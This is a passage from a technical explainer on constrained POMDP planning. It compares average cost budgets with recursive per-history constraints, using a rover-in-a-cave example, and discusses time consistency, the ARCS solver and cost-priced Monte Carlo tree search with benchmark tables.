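| Replans without expecting to | take a reading | tunnel B | tunnel A | about 6 |
| Knows that it will replan | safe course | – | – | 10 |

Randomising would not make replanning better than the safe course. Even if tunnel B cost nothing, the rover could enter tunnel A with probability at most 5/8 after a "rocky" reading, since $8 \times 5/8 = 5$. Its expected reward would be $6 + 0.5 \times 7.5 = 9.75$, below the safe course's 10.

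In Haviv's example, replanning has the opposite effect. An agent that replans at $y$ with the original limit switches to $b$ and earns more, but the share of time in bad states, averaged over all runs, rises to 0.15. This exceeds the limit from $x$, even though each new plan meets the limit from the point where it starts.

A designer who wants to limit the average can collect the full reward of 12 by telling the rover not to replan, accepting that it will sometimes ignore a warning. Replanning prevents this in the cave but loses about half the reward.

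### Time consistency

Economists described the same three kinds of behavior decades earlier. Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) is about people whose preferences change as a date approaches. Someone might prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take the £100 when day 30 arrives. People who do not foresee this change keep abandoning their plans, while those who foresee it can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan they will actually follow. The rover's preferences never change, but it faces a similar choice because replanning applies the same budget to fewer possible futures.

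In stochastic programming, which studies decisions made in stages under uncertainty, the corresponding property is *time consistency*. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) explains that a problem has this property if the original strategies remain optimal when the decision maker solves the problem again at every later step. The paper shows that ordinary expected-cost minimization is time consistent but can lose this property when a limit on an expectation is added.

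Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requires that optimal decisions not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. The rover's original plan fails this test because, after "rocky", it relies on savings from runs where the reading is "clear". Shapiro adds that people can still carry out a time-inconsistent plan, and the rover could do so by not replanning.

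Time inconsistency can also come from the way a problem measures risk. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. The first stage has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent can then incur a cost of 10 in either case, for a total of 10 or 20 and a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent instead incurs a cost of 20 after a free first stage, 10 more than necessary, so that the total is always 20. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) explains that the expected cost before an observation is the average of the expected costs after it, but variance lacks this property. The cave problem uses expected cost, so its inconsistency comes only from where the limit applies.

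One way to restore consistency is to let the limit change with the observations. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) treats the current limit as part of the state. After each observation, the limit can rise or fall as long as the expected change is zero. In the cave, the limit would start at 5 and then rise to 8 after "rocky" or fall to 2 after "clear", which averages 5. A rover that replanned with these limits would enter tunnel A after either reading and earn the full 12.

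This makes the plan consistent but no safer. Chow and Pavone also track a changing limit, and report that in the lottery the winner then saves. With a 0.1 probability of winning, their plan has an expected reward of 12. But squandering the money after a win and doing without the yacht after a loss has an expected reward of 14, and the expected share of time broke is 0.28, within the limit of 0.3. Their own method should therefore result in the winner squandering the money.

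Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show how much time consistency depends on the criterion the agent uses later. For a broad class of risk measures and any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct later criteria under which that policy is time consistent. These criteria consider only outcomes in which the policy does no worse than the alternative. We therefore cannot tell from consistency alone whether a limit of 8 after a "rocky" reading is acceptable. A designer who thinks it is too high has to specify the limit after each history, as Ho and colleagues do with their recursive constraint.

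## Constraining expected cost after every history

A recursively constrained POMDP, or RC-POMDP, has the same states, actions, observations, rewards, costs and budget $\hat{c}$ as a C-POMDP. Ho and colleagues add one condition, that the policy must also meet the budget after every history it can reach, counting the cost already incurred.

### Cost so far and cost still to come

After $t$ steps, the *cost charged so far* is

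$$W(h_t) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\tau}\, C(b_\tau,a_\tau),$$

where $C(b_\tau,a_\tau)$ is the expected cost of action $a_\tau$ at the belief the agent held when it took that action. Before the first step, $W$ is zero.

Let $V_C^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the policy's expected future cost after history $h_t$. It depends on the history and not only on the belief, because two agents with the same belief may have spent different amounts and may therefore have to act differently. The future cost starts $t$ steps late, so it counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *recursive constraint* is

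$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^{\pi}(h_t) \le \hat{c} \quad \text{for every history } h_t \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach.}$$

At $t=0$ the recursive constraint is the same as the average budget constraint, so any policy that satisfies the recursive constraint also satisfies the average one. Histories that begin with actions the policy never takes do not matter.

The constraint is easier to use when it refers to what the agent has left. Subtracting $W(h_t)$ from both sides and dividing by $\gamma^t$ gives $V_C^{\pi}(h_t) \le d(h_t)$, where

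$$d(h_t) = \frac{\hat{c} - W(h_t)}{\gamma^{t}}$$

is the *remaining budget*. It starts at $\hat{c}$. If the agent has belief $b$ after history $h$ and takes action $a$, the action adds $\gamma^t C(b,a)$ to $W$, and the remaining budget after the next history $h'$ is

$$d(h') = \frac{d(h) - C(b,a)}{\gamma}.$$

For example, suppose the budget is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. A first action with an expected cost of 2 leaves a budget of $(5-2)/0.9 \approx 3.33$. A second action with an expected cost of 1 leaves $(3.33-1)/0.9 \approx 2.59$. Discounted to the first step, the two expected costs total $2 + 0.9 = 2.9$ and the remaining budget is $0.81 \times 2.59 \approx 2.1$, which add up to the original 5.

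Kim and colleagues had already used this recursion, under the name "admissible cost", to guide their search for C-POMDP policies. They took the idea from Piunovskiy and Mao (2000). Ho and colleagues instead use the recursion to define which policies are acceptable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies it to agents that learn from recorded data, adding the remaining budget to the state and dividing that budget by $\gamma$ at each step.

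Ho and colleagues call a policy *$k$-admissible* if it satisfies the constraint after every reachable history of length 0 to $k-1$, where the designer chooses $k$. With $k=1$, the constraint applies only to the empty history, and the problem is an ordinary C-POMDP. They concentrate on *admissible* policies, which satisfy the constraint after every reachable history, however long. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own remaining budget, and the policy must stay within all of them.

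### Which policies survive in the cave

In the numerical version of the cave problem, tunnel B earns nothing and costs 5 once the rover has driven up to the tunnels. These numbers appear in JPL's *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (2025), a poster about the project from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The rover then has five deterministic policies to choose from:

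| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost from the start | Expected cost after "rocky" | Expected cost after "clear" | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | 10 | 5 | – | – | yes |
| Tunnel A after either reading | 12 | 5 | 8 | 2 | no |
| Tunnel B after "rocky", A after "clear" | 6 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 | yes |
| Tunnel A after "rocky", B after "clear" | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 5 | no |
| Tunnel B after either reading | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |

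Taking the reading costs nothing, and there is no discounting, so the rover still has a cost budget of 5 whichever reading it gets. Tunnel A costs 8 after "rocky", which rules out both policies that enter it after that reading. One of them, the best C-POMDP policy, is 1-admissible but not 2-admissible, since it breaks the constraint at the first observation.

The best policy still allowed is to take the safe course, which has a reward of 10. Ho and colleagues' solver found this policy, and the remaining budget did not fall below zero in any test run. A rover whose planner accounted for later replanning would also take the safe course, but an RC-POMDP planner does not have to predict its own replanning.

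The rover also cannot satisfy the constraint by entering tunnel A only some of the time. Entering after "rocky" incurs a charge of 8, which takes the remaining budget from 5 to −3. Any policy that enters after "rocky" with positive probability, however small, can therefore reach a history that breaks the constraint.

### The same budget after every observation

The difference between the two kinds of constraint comes down to how the planner may divide what is left among the possible next observations. Suppose the agent has belief $b$ and remaining budget $d$ after history $h$, and takes action $a$. Let $hao$ be the history after it then observes $o$. If the budget had to hold only on average from $h$, the policy would have to satisfy

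$$C(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_C^{\pi}(hao) \le d.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_C^{\pi}(hao) \le m, \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{d - C(b,a)}{\gamma}.$$

This limits only the weighted sum. In the cave, $m$ is 5, so the planner can allow 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "clear".

Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, describes a method by Chen and Blankenship that makes this freedom explicit for problems with visible states. At each step, the planner chooses an action and sets a new cost limit for each possible next state.

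The recursive constraint removes that choice. It requires

$$V_C^{\pi}(hao) \le m \quad \text{for every } o \text{ with } P(o \mid b,a) > 0.$$

The limit $m$ is the same for every observation because it depends only on the old budget and the action's expected cost, both of which the agent knows before it observes anything. If every term is at most $m$, their weighted average is too, so the recursive constraint implies the average one. The average constraint does not imply the recursive one, because terms of 8 and 2 can have a weighted average of at most $m$ even when 8 exceeds $m$.

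The probability of an observation therefore no longer affects the expected cost the agent may incur after it. In the alarm example with a budget of 1, the limit after an alarm falls from 16.2 to 1 and stays at 1 however rare alarms become. Proceeding has a cost of 12, so the agent stops at every alarm, and its expected reward falls from 10 to 9.5. After a "clear" reading, it uses 0.2 of its budget and cannot transfer the other 0.8 to runs with an alarm.

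Kim and colleagues use the same equal division inside their solver, but only to save computation. The solver gives each observation a share of $m$ in proportion to its probability. The sum weights the cost after each observation by that same probability, so the limit after every observation is exactly $m$. "Ideally, we should not impose such a constraint on each observation," they write, but comparing all the uneven divisions would take too long. Their agent can still exceed the budget, because it may draw at random between a high-cost and a low-cost option and then reset its remaining budget to the expected cost of the option it has drawn.

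### A budget that never falls below zero

A simpler check on whether a policy is admissible is whether $d(h) \ge 0$ after every history the policy can reach. Any policy that satisfies $V_C^{\pi}(h) \le d(h)$ after those histories must pass, because costs are nonnegative and expected future cost is therefore nonnegative too.

The converse also holds. If the remaining budget never falls below zero, the charges along any run total at most $\hat{c}$. The average total over all runs that pass through a history $h_t$ is therefore also at most $\hat{c}$. This average equals $W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C^{\pi}(h_t)$, so the recursive constraint holds at $h_t$.

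This is why Ho and colleagues can measure violations by counting the test runs in which the remaining budget becomes negative. Although $V_C^{\pi}(h)$ is an average over future observations, the agent cannot offset a high expected cost after one observation with a low expected cost after another, because the constraint applies again after each of them. The only average that still matters is the one inside $C(b,a)$, over the states the agent cannot distinguish when it acts.

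Piunovskiy studies problems in which the agent sees the state and faces a sample-path constraint on total discounted cost. An RC-POMDP has the same form if the belief replaces the state and the expected cost $C(b,a)$ replaces the actual cost. Much of Piunovskiy's analysis therefore has a counterpart in the results of Ho and colleagues.

### Why the best policy need not randomise

The first of their three main theorems is that an RC-POMDP with an admissible policy has a deterministic optimal policy. C-POMDPs lack this property.

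The proof starts with an optimal policy that randomises between two actions after some history. Histories record the agent's actions, so each action leads to its own set of later histories, and the constraint has to hold in both sets. Each action must therefore fit within the budget by itself. If the agent always takes the action with the higher expected reward, the policy remains admissible and its expected reward is at least as high as before. Repeating this at every history where the policy randomises produces a deterministic policy.

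In Kim and colleagues' waiting problem, where acting costs 1 and the average budget is 0.95, the best policy acts at once with probability 0.95 and earns an expected reward of 0.95. Under the recursive constraint, acting at once would leave a budget of $(0.95-1)/0.9 \approx -0.06$, so the agent may not do it with any positive probability. If it waits one step, its remaining budget grows to $0.95/0.9 \approx 1.06$, which is enough to act. The best admissible policy is to wait one step and then act, for an expected reward of 0.81.

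The theorem covers only policies that satisfy the constraint indefinitely. With a finite $k$, the constraint stops applying after some step, and an agent that randomises at that point may still average a high-cost action with a low-cost one.

### Belief and remaining budget as the state

An agent in an RC-POMDP has to consider its remaining budget as well as its belief, whereas in an unconstrained POMDP it can act on its belief alone. Suppose two rovers both assign probability 0.3 to a tunnel being rocky, which makes the expected cost of entering 3. The rover with 4 left in its budget may enter, but the rover with 1 left may not.

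The pair $(b,d)$ is enough, however. Once the agent has chosen an action and received an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief and the recursion gives the new budget. Neither calculation uses anything else from the history, so the pair is a Markov state. The highest reward an admissible policy can earn from it satisfies

$$V^*(b,d) = \max_a \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*\big(b^o,\, m\big) \Big], \qquad m = \frac{d - C(b,a)}{\gamma},$$

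where the maximum is over actions after which every possible next pair still has an admissible policy. In the cave, the planner can now decide what to do after "rocky" without knowing what the rover would have done after "clear", because the budget after "rocky" is 5 in any case. This restores the independence between subproblems that the average budget took away.

The second theorem makes this precise using a *Bellman backup*, which recalculates the value of each pair from the values of the pairs that can follow it. The backup selects the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$. Ho and colleagues prove that applying the backup to the values of an optimal admissible policy leaves the expected reward unchanged and produces a policy that is still admissible.

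The reward cannot rise, because the original policy was already optimal, and it cannot fall, because the original action is still available. To show that the policy stays admissible, Ho and colleagues assign an infinite expected cost to every pair without an admissible policy. Any action with a nonzero probability of leading to such a pair then has an infinite expected cost too, so the backup never selects it.

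With a correct model, replanning is therefore harmless as long as the agent carries over its remaining budget and keeps the recursive constraint in the new problem. A rover that used 2 of its budget of 5 and then replanned with a fresh 5 could use 7 in total. If it treated the remaining budget as an average limit, the new plan could exceed that budget after some of the next observations and offset the excess with lower costs after others.

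Piunovskiy works out such a policy for a single-server queue. A customer who arrives while the server is busy must leave, which incurs a penalty. The server can work faster at an extra charge of $e$ per step, but the total charge must never exceed a fixed budget. With discounted penalties and undiscounted charges, the best policy depends only on whether the server is busy and how much of the budget remains. The server works fast whenever it is busy and the remaining budget is at least $e$.

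### Why repeated backups converge

A planner can start from a rough estimate and apply the backup repeatedly. The third theorem shows that the estimated rewards approach the optimal ones if the starting estimate of expected cost is at most $d$ for each pair $(b,d)$ that has an admissible policy and infinite for every other pair.

With this start, the backup's cost test separates the actions correctly. If every next pair has an admissible policy, each has an estimated cost of at most $m$, so the action's estimated cost is at most $C(b,a) + \gamma m = d$ and the action passes. If any next pair has no admissible policy, the estimate is infinite and the action fails. The equal budget also lets the planner test each next pair against the same $m$.

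The same actions pass in every later round, so the planner can discard the others and solve an ordinary unconstrained problem with fewer actions. Each backup then multiplies the largest error in the estimated rewards by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a hundred backups reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size.

Only the reward has a unique limit. Two optimal policies may earn the same reward at different expected costs, and the theorem does not guarantee the one with the lower cost. Piunovskiy proves a similar result for visible states and bounded losses, showing that the backup has a unique bounded solution wherever the agent can still meet its cost limit.

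The theorem assumes that the planner is given the pairs that have an admissible policy. Finding those pairs and handling infinitely many possible pairs are both large parts of a practical solver's work.

### Bad luck and blind choices

The actual cost of an admissible policy can still exceed the budget. A rover that enters tunnel A after a "clear" reading has an expected cost of 2, but in one out of five such runs the tunnel is rocky and the cost is 10. Ho and colleagues accept this because the rover cannot tell those runs from the others when it decides. They see the recursive constraint as a compromise between limiting the average cost over all histories and limiting the worst case. It lets a rover with five "clear" readings enter the tunnel at an expected cost of about 0.01, whereas a limit on actual cost would keep that rover out.

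But a constraint on expected cost treats a certain cost of 5 the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a cost of 5,000, even though the second could turn out far more severe. Ho and colleagues suggest that some applications may need a limit on probability or on a measure of risk instead. Designers could also impose these limits after every history.

The constraint can even make it worthwhile for the agent to skip an observation. Suppose the rover could enter tunnel A without taking a reading. This policy would have an expected cost of 5 and a reward of 12, so it would be admissible, and a planner would choose it over the safe course. Yet the rover would hit rocks as often as if it took a reading and entered regardless of the result, which is inadmissible.

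In an ordinary POMDP or a C-POMDP, a free reading never lowers the best achievable reward, because the agent can ignore it. In an RC-POMDP, a free reading can lower that reward, because the agent may no longer enter the tunnel once a reading raises the belief to 0.8. The recursive constraint stops an agent from acting against a warning it has received, but a designer who wants the agent to seek warnings has to build that into the problem. In the numerical cave example, the rover cannot reach tunnel A without getting the reading.

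### Saving early to spend later

An agent can no longer offset costs between histories, but it can still offset them over time within a single run. With a budget of 5 and no discounting, a rover that incurs no cost for ten steps can take an action with an expected cost of 5 on the eleventh. Gan and Mandal object to this as well, and cap expected future cost after every history, regardless of how little cost the agent has already incurred.

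Discounting makes the effect much larger, because the agent divides its remaining budget by $\gamma$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, one unspent unit becomes about 1.7 units after 10 steps and 13 after 50. A rover that starts with a budget of 5 and spends nothing for 50 steps may then take an action with an expected cost of 65. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit would be about 970.

Whether this growth makes sense depends on why the designer discounts. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the probability that a run continues for another step. At 0.95, only about 7.7% of runs would reach step 50, so a cost of 65 at that step would add 5 to the average cost computed from the start. On this reading, the budget grows because the runs that have already ended did not use all of theirs. Low costs in short runs then offset high costs in long ones, and the agent can know that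 it is in a long run when it takes the high-cost action. The recursive constraint does not prevent this offsetting, because a run that has stopped has no later histories to constrain.

This growth cannot describe a physical supply such as a battery, whose charge does not rise from 5 units to 65 over 50 idle steps. Piunovskiy's method allows different discount factors for rewards and costs. If the cost factor is 1, the recursion becomes $d(h') = d(h) - C(b,a)$, and the remaining budget never increases.

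### When damage comes to light later

A charge never changes once it is in $W$. Suppose the rover reads "clear" and enters tunnel A at an expected cost of 2, which leaves 3 from its budget of 5. On the far side, it checks its wheels and finds that the tunnel was rocky. The actual cost was 10, but $W$ is still 2 and the rover still has 3 left.

If the rover uses the 3, the expected cost of the whole run, given everything it now knows, is 13. The recursive constraint limits the sum of the expected costs, each estimated when the rover acted, so it does not keep this updated expectation within the budget. Likewise, if the wheels turn out to be undamaged, the 2 is not returned to the rover's budget.

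The alternative would be to charge in hindsight, recalculating past costs whenever the agent learns more about past states. The table shows what this would do if the rover entered at a belief of 0.2 and the wheel check then indicated damage:

| Accuracy of the wheel check | Probability that the tunnel was rocky | Charge in hindsight | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
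| 80% | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 6.9 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | −5 |

With the 90% check, a bad result would push the remaining budget below zero, and no later action could restore it. Entering the tunnel would therefore be inadmissible from the start, although it would be admissible with a less accurate check or none. The check does not affect the wheels, so a rover that could choose whether to run it would skip it. With a perfect check, charging in hindsight would limit the actual cost of every run, and even the rover with five "clear" readings would have to stay out.

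Charging for an action when it is taken avoids these effects, but it can leave a damaged rover with budget to spend. Kim and colleagues, who charge in the same way, suggest adding actual costs to the state if the policy should respond to them. A designer can also include wheel condition in the hidden state and assign a higher cost to driving on damaged wheels. Suppose the next stretch costs 2 with sound wheels and 6 with damaged ones. If a perfectly accurate check shows damage, the charge for the tunnel would still be 2, but a rover with 3 left in its budget would have to stop or find an easier route.

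## Computing policies that obey the recursive constraint

ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search), an algorithm by Ho and colleagues, searches for the pairs of belief and remaining budget that have an admissible policy. It starts from the pair $(b_0,\hat{c})$ and considers only pairs the agent could reach. It does all its planning before the agent acts and handles a single kind of cost.

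### Bounds to start from

ARCS keeps an upper and a lower bound on both reward and cost. It first ignores reward and uses SARSOP, an ordinary POMDP solver, to try to find the policy with the lowest expected cost. If this policy is admissible, its reward is a lower bound on the reward of the best admissible policy. For the upper bound on reward, ARCS ignores the budget and calculates an optimistic estimate. It calculates an optimistic estimate of cost in the same way.

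In the cave, the minimum-cost policy takes the reading, then enters tunnel B after "rocky" and tunnel A after "clear". It is admissible and earns 6. Without a budget the rover could earn 12, so the best admissible reward lies between 6 and 12.

The minimum-cost policy can be inadmissible even when an admissible policy exists. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent can either take an action that always costs 5 or start a job that costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. The job has the lower expected cost, 4, but if the agent learns the actual cost before incurring it, the job breaks the recursive constraint whenever that cost is 8. Only the first option is admissible, and ARCS has to search to find it.

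### Growing and pruning the tree

ARCS builds a search tree in which each node holds a belief, a remaining budget, the four bounds, and a number of steps that the budget is guaranteed to last. It then repeats three operations.

1. **Sample.** Half the time, ARCS follows the most promising path from the root. It takes the action with the highest upper bound on reward among those that might fit the budget, then the observation that contributes most to the gap between the root's reward bounds. The other half of the time, it picks actions and observations at random until it reaches a new node.
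2. **Back up.** ARCS recalculates each sampled node's bounds from those of its successors. An action can raise the lower bound on reward only if its upper bound on cost is within the remaining budget.
3. **Prune.** ARCS removes a node if even its lower bound on cost exceeds its remaining budget. It also removes the action that led there, however unlikely the observation was, because the constraint has to hold after every observation. If a node has no actions left, ARCS removes that node too. Finally, it drops any action that cannot earn as much as an alternative already shown to be admissible.

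In the cave example, driving up to the tunnels has an upper bound of 12 and the safe course has one of 10, so ARCS explores the tunnels first. After the observation "rocky", tunnel A has a cost of 8 but the rover's remaining cost budget is only 5, so it must take tunnel B, which has a reward of 0. The upper bound for driving up falls to $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 12 = 6$. The safe course has a reward of 10, uses exactly 5 of the cost budget and ends the run, so ARCS prunes driving up.

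The search stops when ARCS has shown that its policy is admissible and the reward bounds at the root are within a user-chosen $\varepsilon$ of each other. In the cave, both bounds are now 10.

### Showing that the budget will last

The tree has a finite depth, but an admissible policy must stay within the budget indefinitely. ARCS therefore assumes that the agent follows the minimum-cost policy from each leaf onward and calculates how long the remaining budget $d$ is sure to last.

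Let $C_{\max}$ be the largest expected cost of a single step under that policy, at any belief. At worst, every step costs this much, so $k$ steps fit the budget if

$$C_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\gamma)\,d/C_{\max}\big)}{\ln \gamma} \right\rfloor.$$

With a remaining budget of 3, a largest step cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first three steps cost at most $1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 \approx 2.85$. A fourth could bring the total to 3.71, so the guarantee covers three steps. If the agent continues forever, the total is at most $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, so an unlimited guarantee requires a budget of 20, unless the minimum-cost policy has no further expected cost from the leaf, in which case any nonnegative budget is enough.

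ARCS passes the guarantee up the tree by taking the smallest $k$ among an action's successors and adding one. The root has an unlimited guarantee only if every leaf the policy can reach has one.

Ho and colleagues describe a policy that passes their test for $k$ steps as $k$-admissible, but their definition requires more than the test shows. Passing for a finite $k$ shows only that the remaining budget will not fall below zero within $k$ steps. For example, a policy that costs 1 at every step passes for three steps with a budget of 3, although its expected total cost is 20 and it breaks the constraint from the start. The test and the definition are equivalent when the guarantee has no step limit, but anyone who stops ARCS early and uses its best policy so far gets only the $k$-step budget guarantee.

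The test can also reject admissible policies. Suppose a machine needs a service that costs 1 now and again every tenth step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the expected total is about 2.49, so a budget of 3 is enough, but the test requires 20. The surplus of 0.51 grows as the agent divides it by $\gamma$ at each step, but the remaining budget takes 70 steps to reach 20. With two possible observations per step, a single policy would have about $10^{21}$ histories of that length. If the budget exactly equaled the expected total, there would be no surplus to grow, and the policy would never pass the test.

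Ho and colleagues' implementation replaces $C_{\max}$ with the largest *total* cost that the minimum-cost policy can have from any belief, which is easier to compute but makes the test much stricter. For a policy that costs 1 at every step, that total is 20, and the test requires a budget of $20/0.05 = 400$.

ARCS is therefore most likely to succeed where the agent can reach a point with no further cost. In most of its benchmarks, the agent can do this by finishing or staying still. The exception is based on the Tiger problem from Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent has to open one of two doors, knows that a tiger is behind one of them, and can listen first. In this version, listening costs 1 and opening a door costs nothing, so the agent can always avoid further cost by opening doors without listening.

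Ho and colleagues prove that ARCS is sound: if it stops, its policy is admissible and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best admissible reward. However, it may run forever even when an admissible policy exists, and they leave open which kinds of problem it can always solve.

### Why ARCS scales worse than ordinary solvers

Ordinary POMDP solvers can reuse a plan at many beliefs. They store the plan's value in each hidden state in a list called an *α-vector*. For example, entering tunnel A costs 10 if it is rocky and 0 if it is clear, so its cost vector is $(10, 0)$. If the agent believes the tunnel is rocky with probability $p$, the expected cost is $10p$. A plan found at one belief therefore improves the solver's estimates at others.

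The vector also gives the correct expected cost in an RC-POMDP, but it is not enough to determine whether the agent may use the plan. The plan must fit the remaining budget now and after every later observation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a simple version of this for visible states: when two histories reach the same state with different accumulated costs, no rule based only on the state and action can always determine correctly whether the action is allowed. ARCS therefore stores separate values at each node, and a better plan at one node improves only the nodes above it.

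To measure the effect, Ho and colleagues set the budget to 1,000, so high that it ruled out nothing. They compared ARCS with SARSOP and with their version of Walraven and Spaan's method, which calls SARSOP repeatedly. Besides Tiger, they used RockSample, in which a rover on a grid decides which rocks to collect. The table gives the reward that each solver could guarantee:

| Problem | Time limit | SARSOP | Walraven and Spaan's method | ARCS |
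|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 300 s | 1.93 | 1.90 | −1.4 |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks | 300 s | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 300 s | 23.9 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 1,000 s | 24.0 | 24.0 | 15.3 |

ARCS does poorly on Tiger even though the problem has only two states. The best policy keeps returning to the same few beliefs, which SARSOP handles with a few vectors, but ARCS creates a new node each time because the remaining budget has changed. On the larger RockSample problem, more than tripling the computing time improved ARCS's result by only 0.4. After 300 seconds on an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks (about 248,000 states) and a budget of 1, ARCS had found only a policy of driving straight to the exit.

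### Remaining budget as a search heuristic

Kim and colleagues combined α-vectors with remaining budgets in 2011. An earlier version of their method sampled only beliefs and had to keep a rapidly growing number of vectors because it did not track the remaining budget at each belief. They therefore sampled pairs of belief and remaining budget.

For each pair and action, the method divides the remaining budget among the possible observations. For each observation, a linear program then finds the mixture of stored plans that yields the most reward within that observation's share. Another linear program chooses the best mixture of actions. With one kind of cost, the method needs to keep at most two pairs of reward and cost vectors for each sampled point.

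This made much larger problems practical. On a three-state problem where the agent has to raise an alarm soon after a change, the two exact methods could plan no more than five or six steps ahead. The approximate method, using 500 sampled pairs, planned more than ten steps ahead without difficulty. It also handled a ticket-booking dialogue with 1,945 states using 50 pairs, and the agent asked more questions when the limit on wrong tickets was tighter.

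However, the method does not enforce the recursive constraint, because the agent resets its budget after each random draw. In the waiting problem, an agent that draws "act now" raises its budget from 0.95 to 1, which is exactly enough to act.

Because the pairs are sampled, the agent can also reach a belief and budget for which every mixture of stored plans costs more than the budget allows. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can break the cost limit, and suggest using upper bounds on cost where this matters, as ARCS later did. They do not explain what the agent should do once its budget is negative. When Ho and colleagues reimplemented the method, they made the agent take the lowest-cost action in that case.

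### One cost price for the whole search

A planner can avoid covering every reachable history in advance by searching again before each action, starting from the current belief. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, do this with an algorithm called CC-POMCP. It simulates possible futures one at a time and records their average rewards and costs in a tree. At each history in a simulation, it chooses the action that maximizes

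$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(h,a) + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}.$$

$Q_R$ and $Q_C$ are the average reward and cost of the simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$, and $N$ counts simulations. The last term favors actions that the search has seldom tried, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly. After each simulation, the algorithm adjusts the cost price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(Q_C(h_0,a) - \hat{c}\big),$$

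where $h_0$ is the history at the root and $\alpha$ is the step size. The price rises if the estimated cost from the root is over the budget and falls if it is under, but never below zero.

The method needs only a simulator. Lee and colleagues ran it on a RockSample problem with 7.4 million states, where its average cost was 0.69 against a budget of 1. Their convergence result holds only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. In the video game Pong, where they assigned a cost to moving the paddle away from the center, the average cost was 25.4 against a budget of 20.

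Lee and colleagues compared their search with a simpler one that blocked any action whose estimated cost was over the budget. The simpler search failed badly on large problems, with an average cost above 16 on the largest RockSample. Its first simulations had such high costs that it soon blocked every action and then chose at random. But on the waiting problem, it found the best deterministic policy. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure, but that policy is also the best admissible one.

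A single penalty per unit of cost cannot produce the best admissible policy in the cave. When the penalty is below 4, entering tunnel A after either reading scores highest. When it is above 4, the highest-scoring policy enters tunnel B after "rocky" and tunnel A after "clear", and earns 6. The safe course earns 10 but never scores highest, because always entering tunnel A has the same expected cost of 5 and earns 2 more.

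The budget that the agent carries into its next search also matters. Lee and colleagues say in their text that the new budget is what the old plan expected to spend after the observation the agent received. In the cave, this would be 8 after "rocky", so the rover would continue into tunnel A. But their pseudocode ignores the observation when it calculates the new budget, which gives 5 after either reading, so the rover would abandon tunnel A after "rocky".

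### A separate price for every history

Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, give each history its own price. A new history starts with the price of the one before it. Whenever a simulation passes through history $h$ and takes action $a$, the search updates

$$\lambda(h) \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda(h) + \alpha\,(Q_C(h,a) - d(h))\big),$$

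where it estimates $d(h)$ with the same recursion that defines the remaining budget in an RC-POMDP.

In the cave, the multiplier after "rocky" can now rise above 4, so that the rover takes tunnel B, while the multiplier at the root stays at zero. Driving up to the tunnels then has a value of 6, and the search can choose the safe course.

Stocco and colleagues present this as a better way to solve C-POMDPs, but it fits RC-POMDPs more closely, and they also suggest using it for those. In the alarm example with a budget of 1, the search would learn to stop at every alarm, as an RC-POMDP requires, but it would miss the best C-POMDP policy.

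They compared the two kinds of price on three problems. In their version of Tiger, opening a door can take the agent over its budget. In LightDark, a robot has to move toward a light to find out where it is, and then reach a goal without entering a high-cost region. Spillpoint is about injecting carbon dioxide underground without leaks. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a single price and the second is for separate prices:

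| Problem | Runs | Budget | Runs over budget | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Tiger | 100 | 0.9 | 59% → 27% | −4.83 → −16.17 | 0.66 → 0.30 |
| Constrained LightDark | 100 | 0.1 | 10% → 2% | 30.31 → 28.00 | 0.092 → 0.017 |
| Constrained Spillpoint | 10 | 0 | 80% → 90% | 3.90 → 3.93 | 0.001 → 0.001 |

"Runs over budget" are those whose cost exceeded the budget by the end, unlike the violation rate that Ho and colleagues measure.

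On Tiger, using separate penalty weights cut the share of runs over budget by more than half but greatly reduced reward. The older method, which uses a single weight, already kept the average cost within budget, so it did better by the C-POMDP standard.

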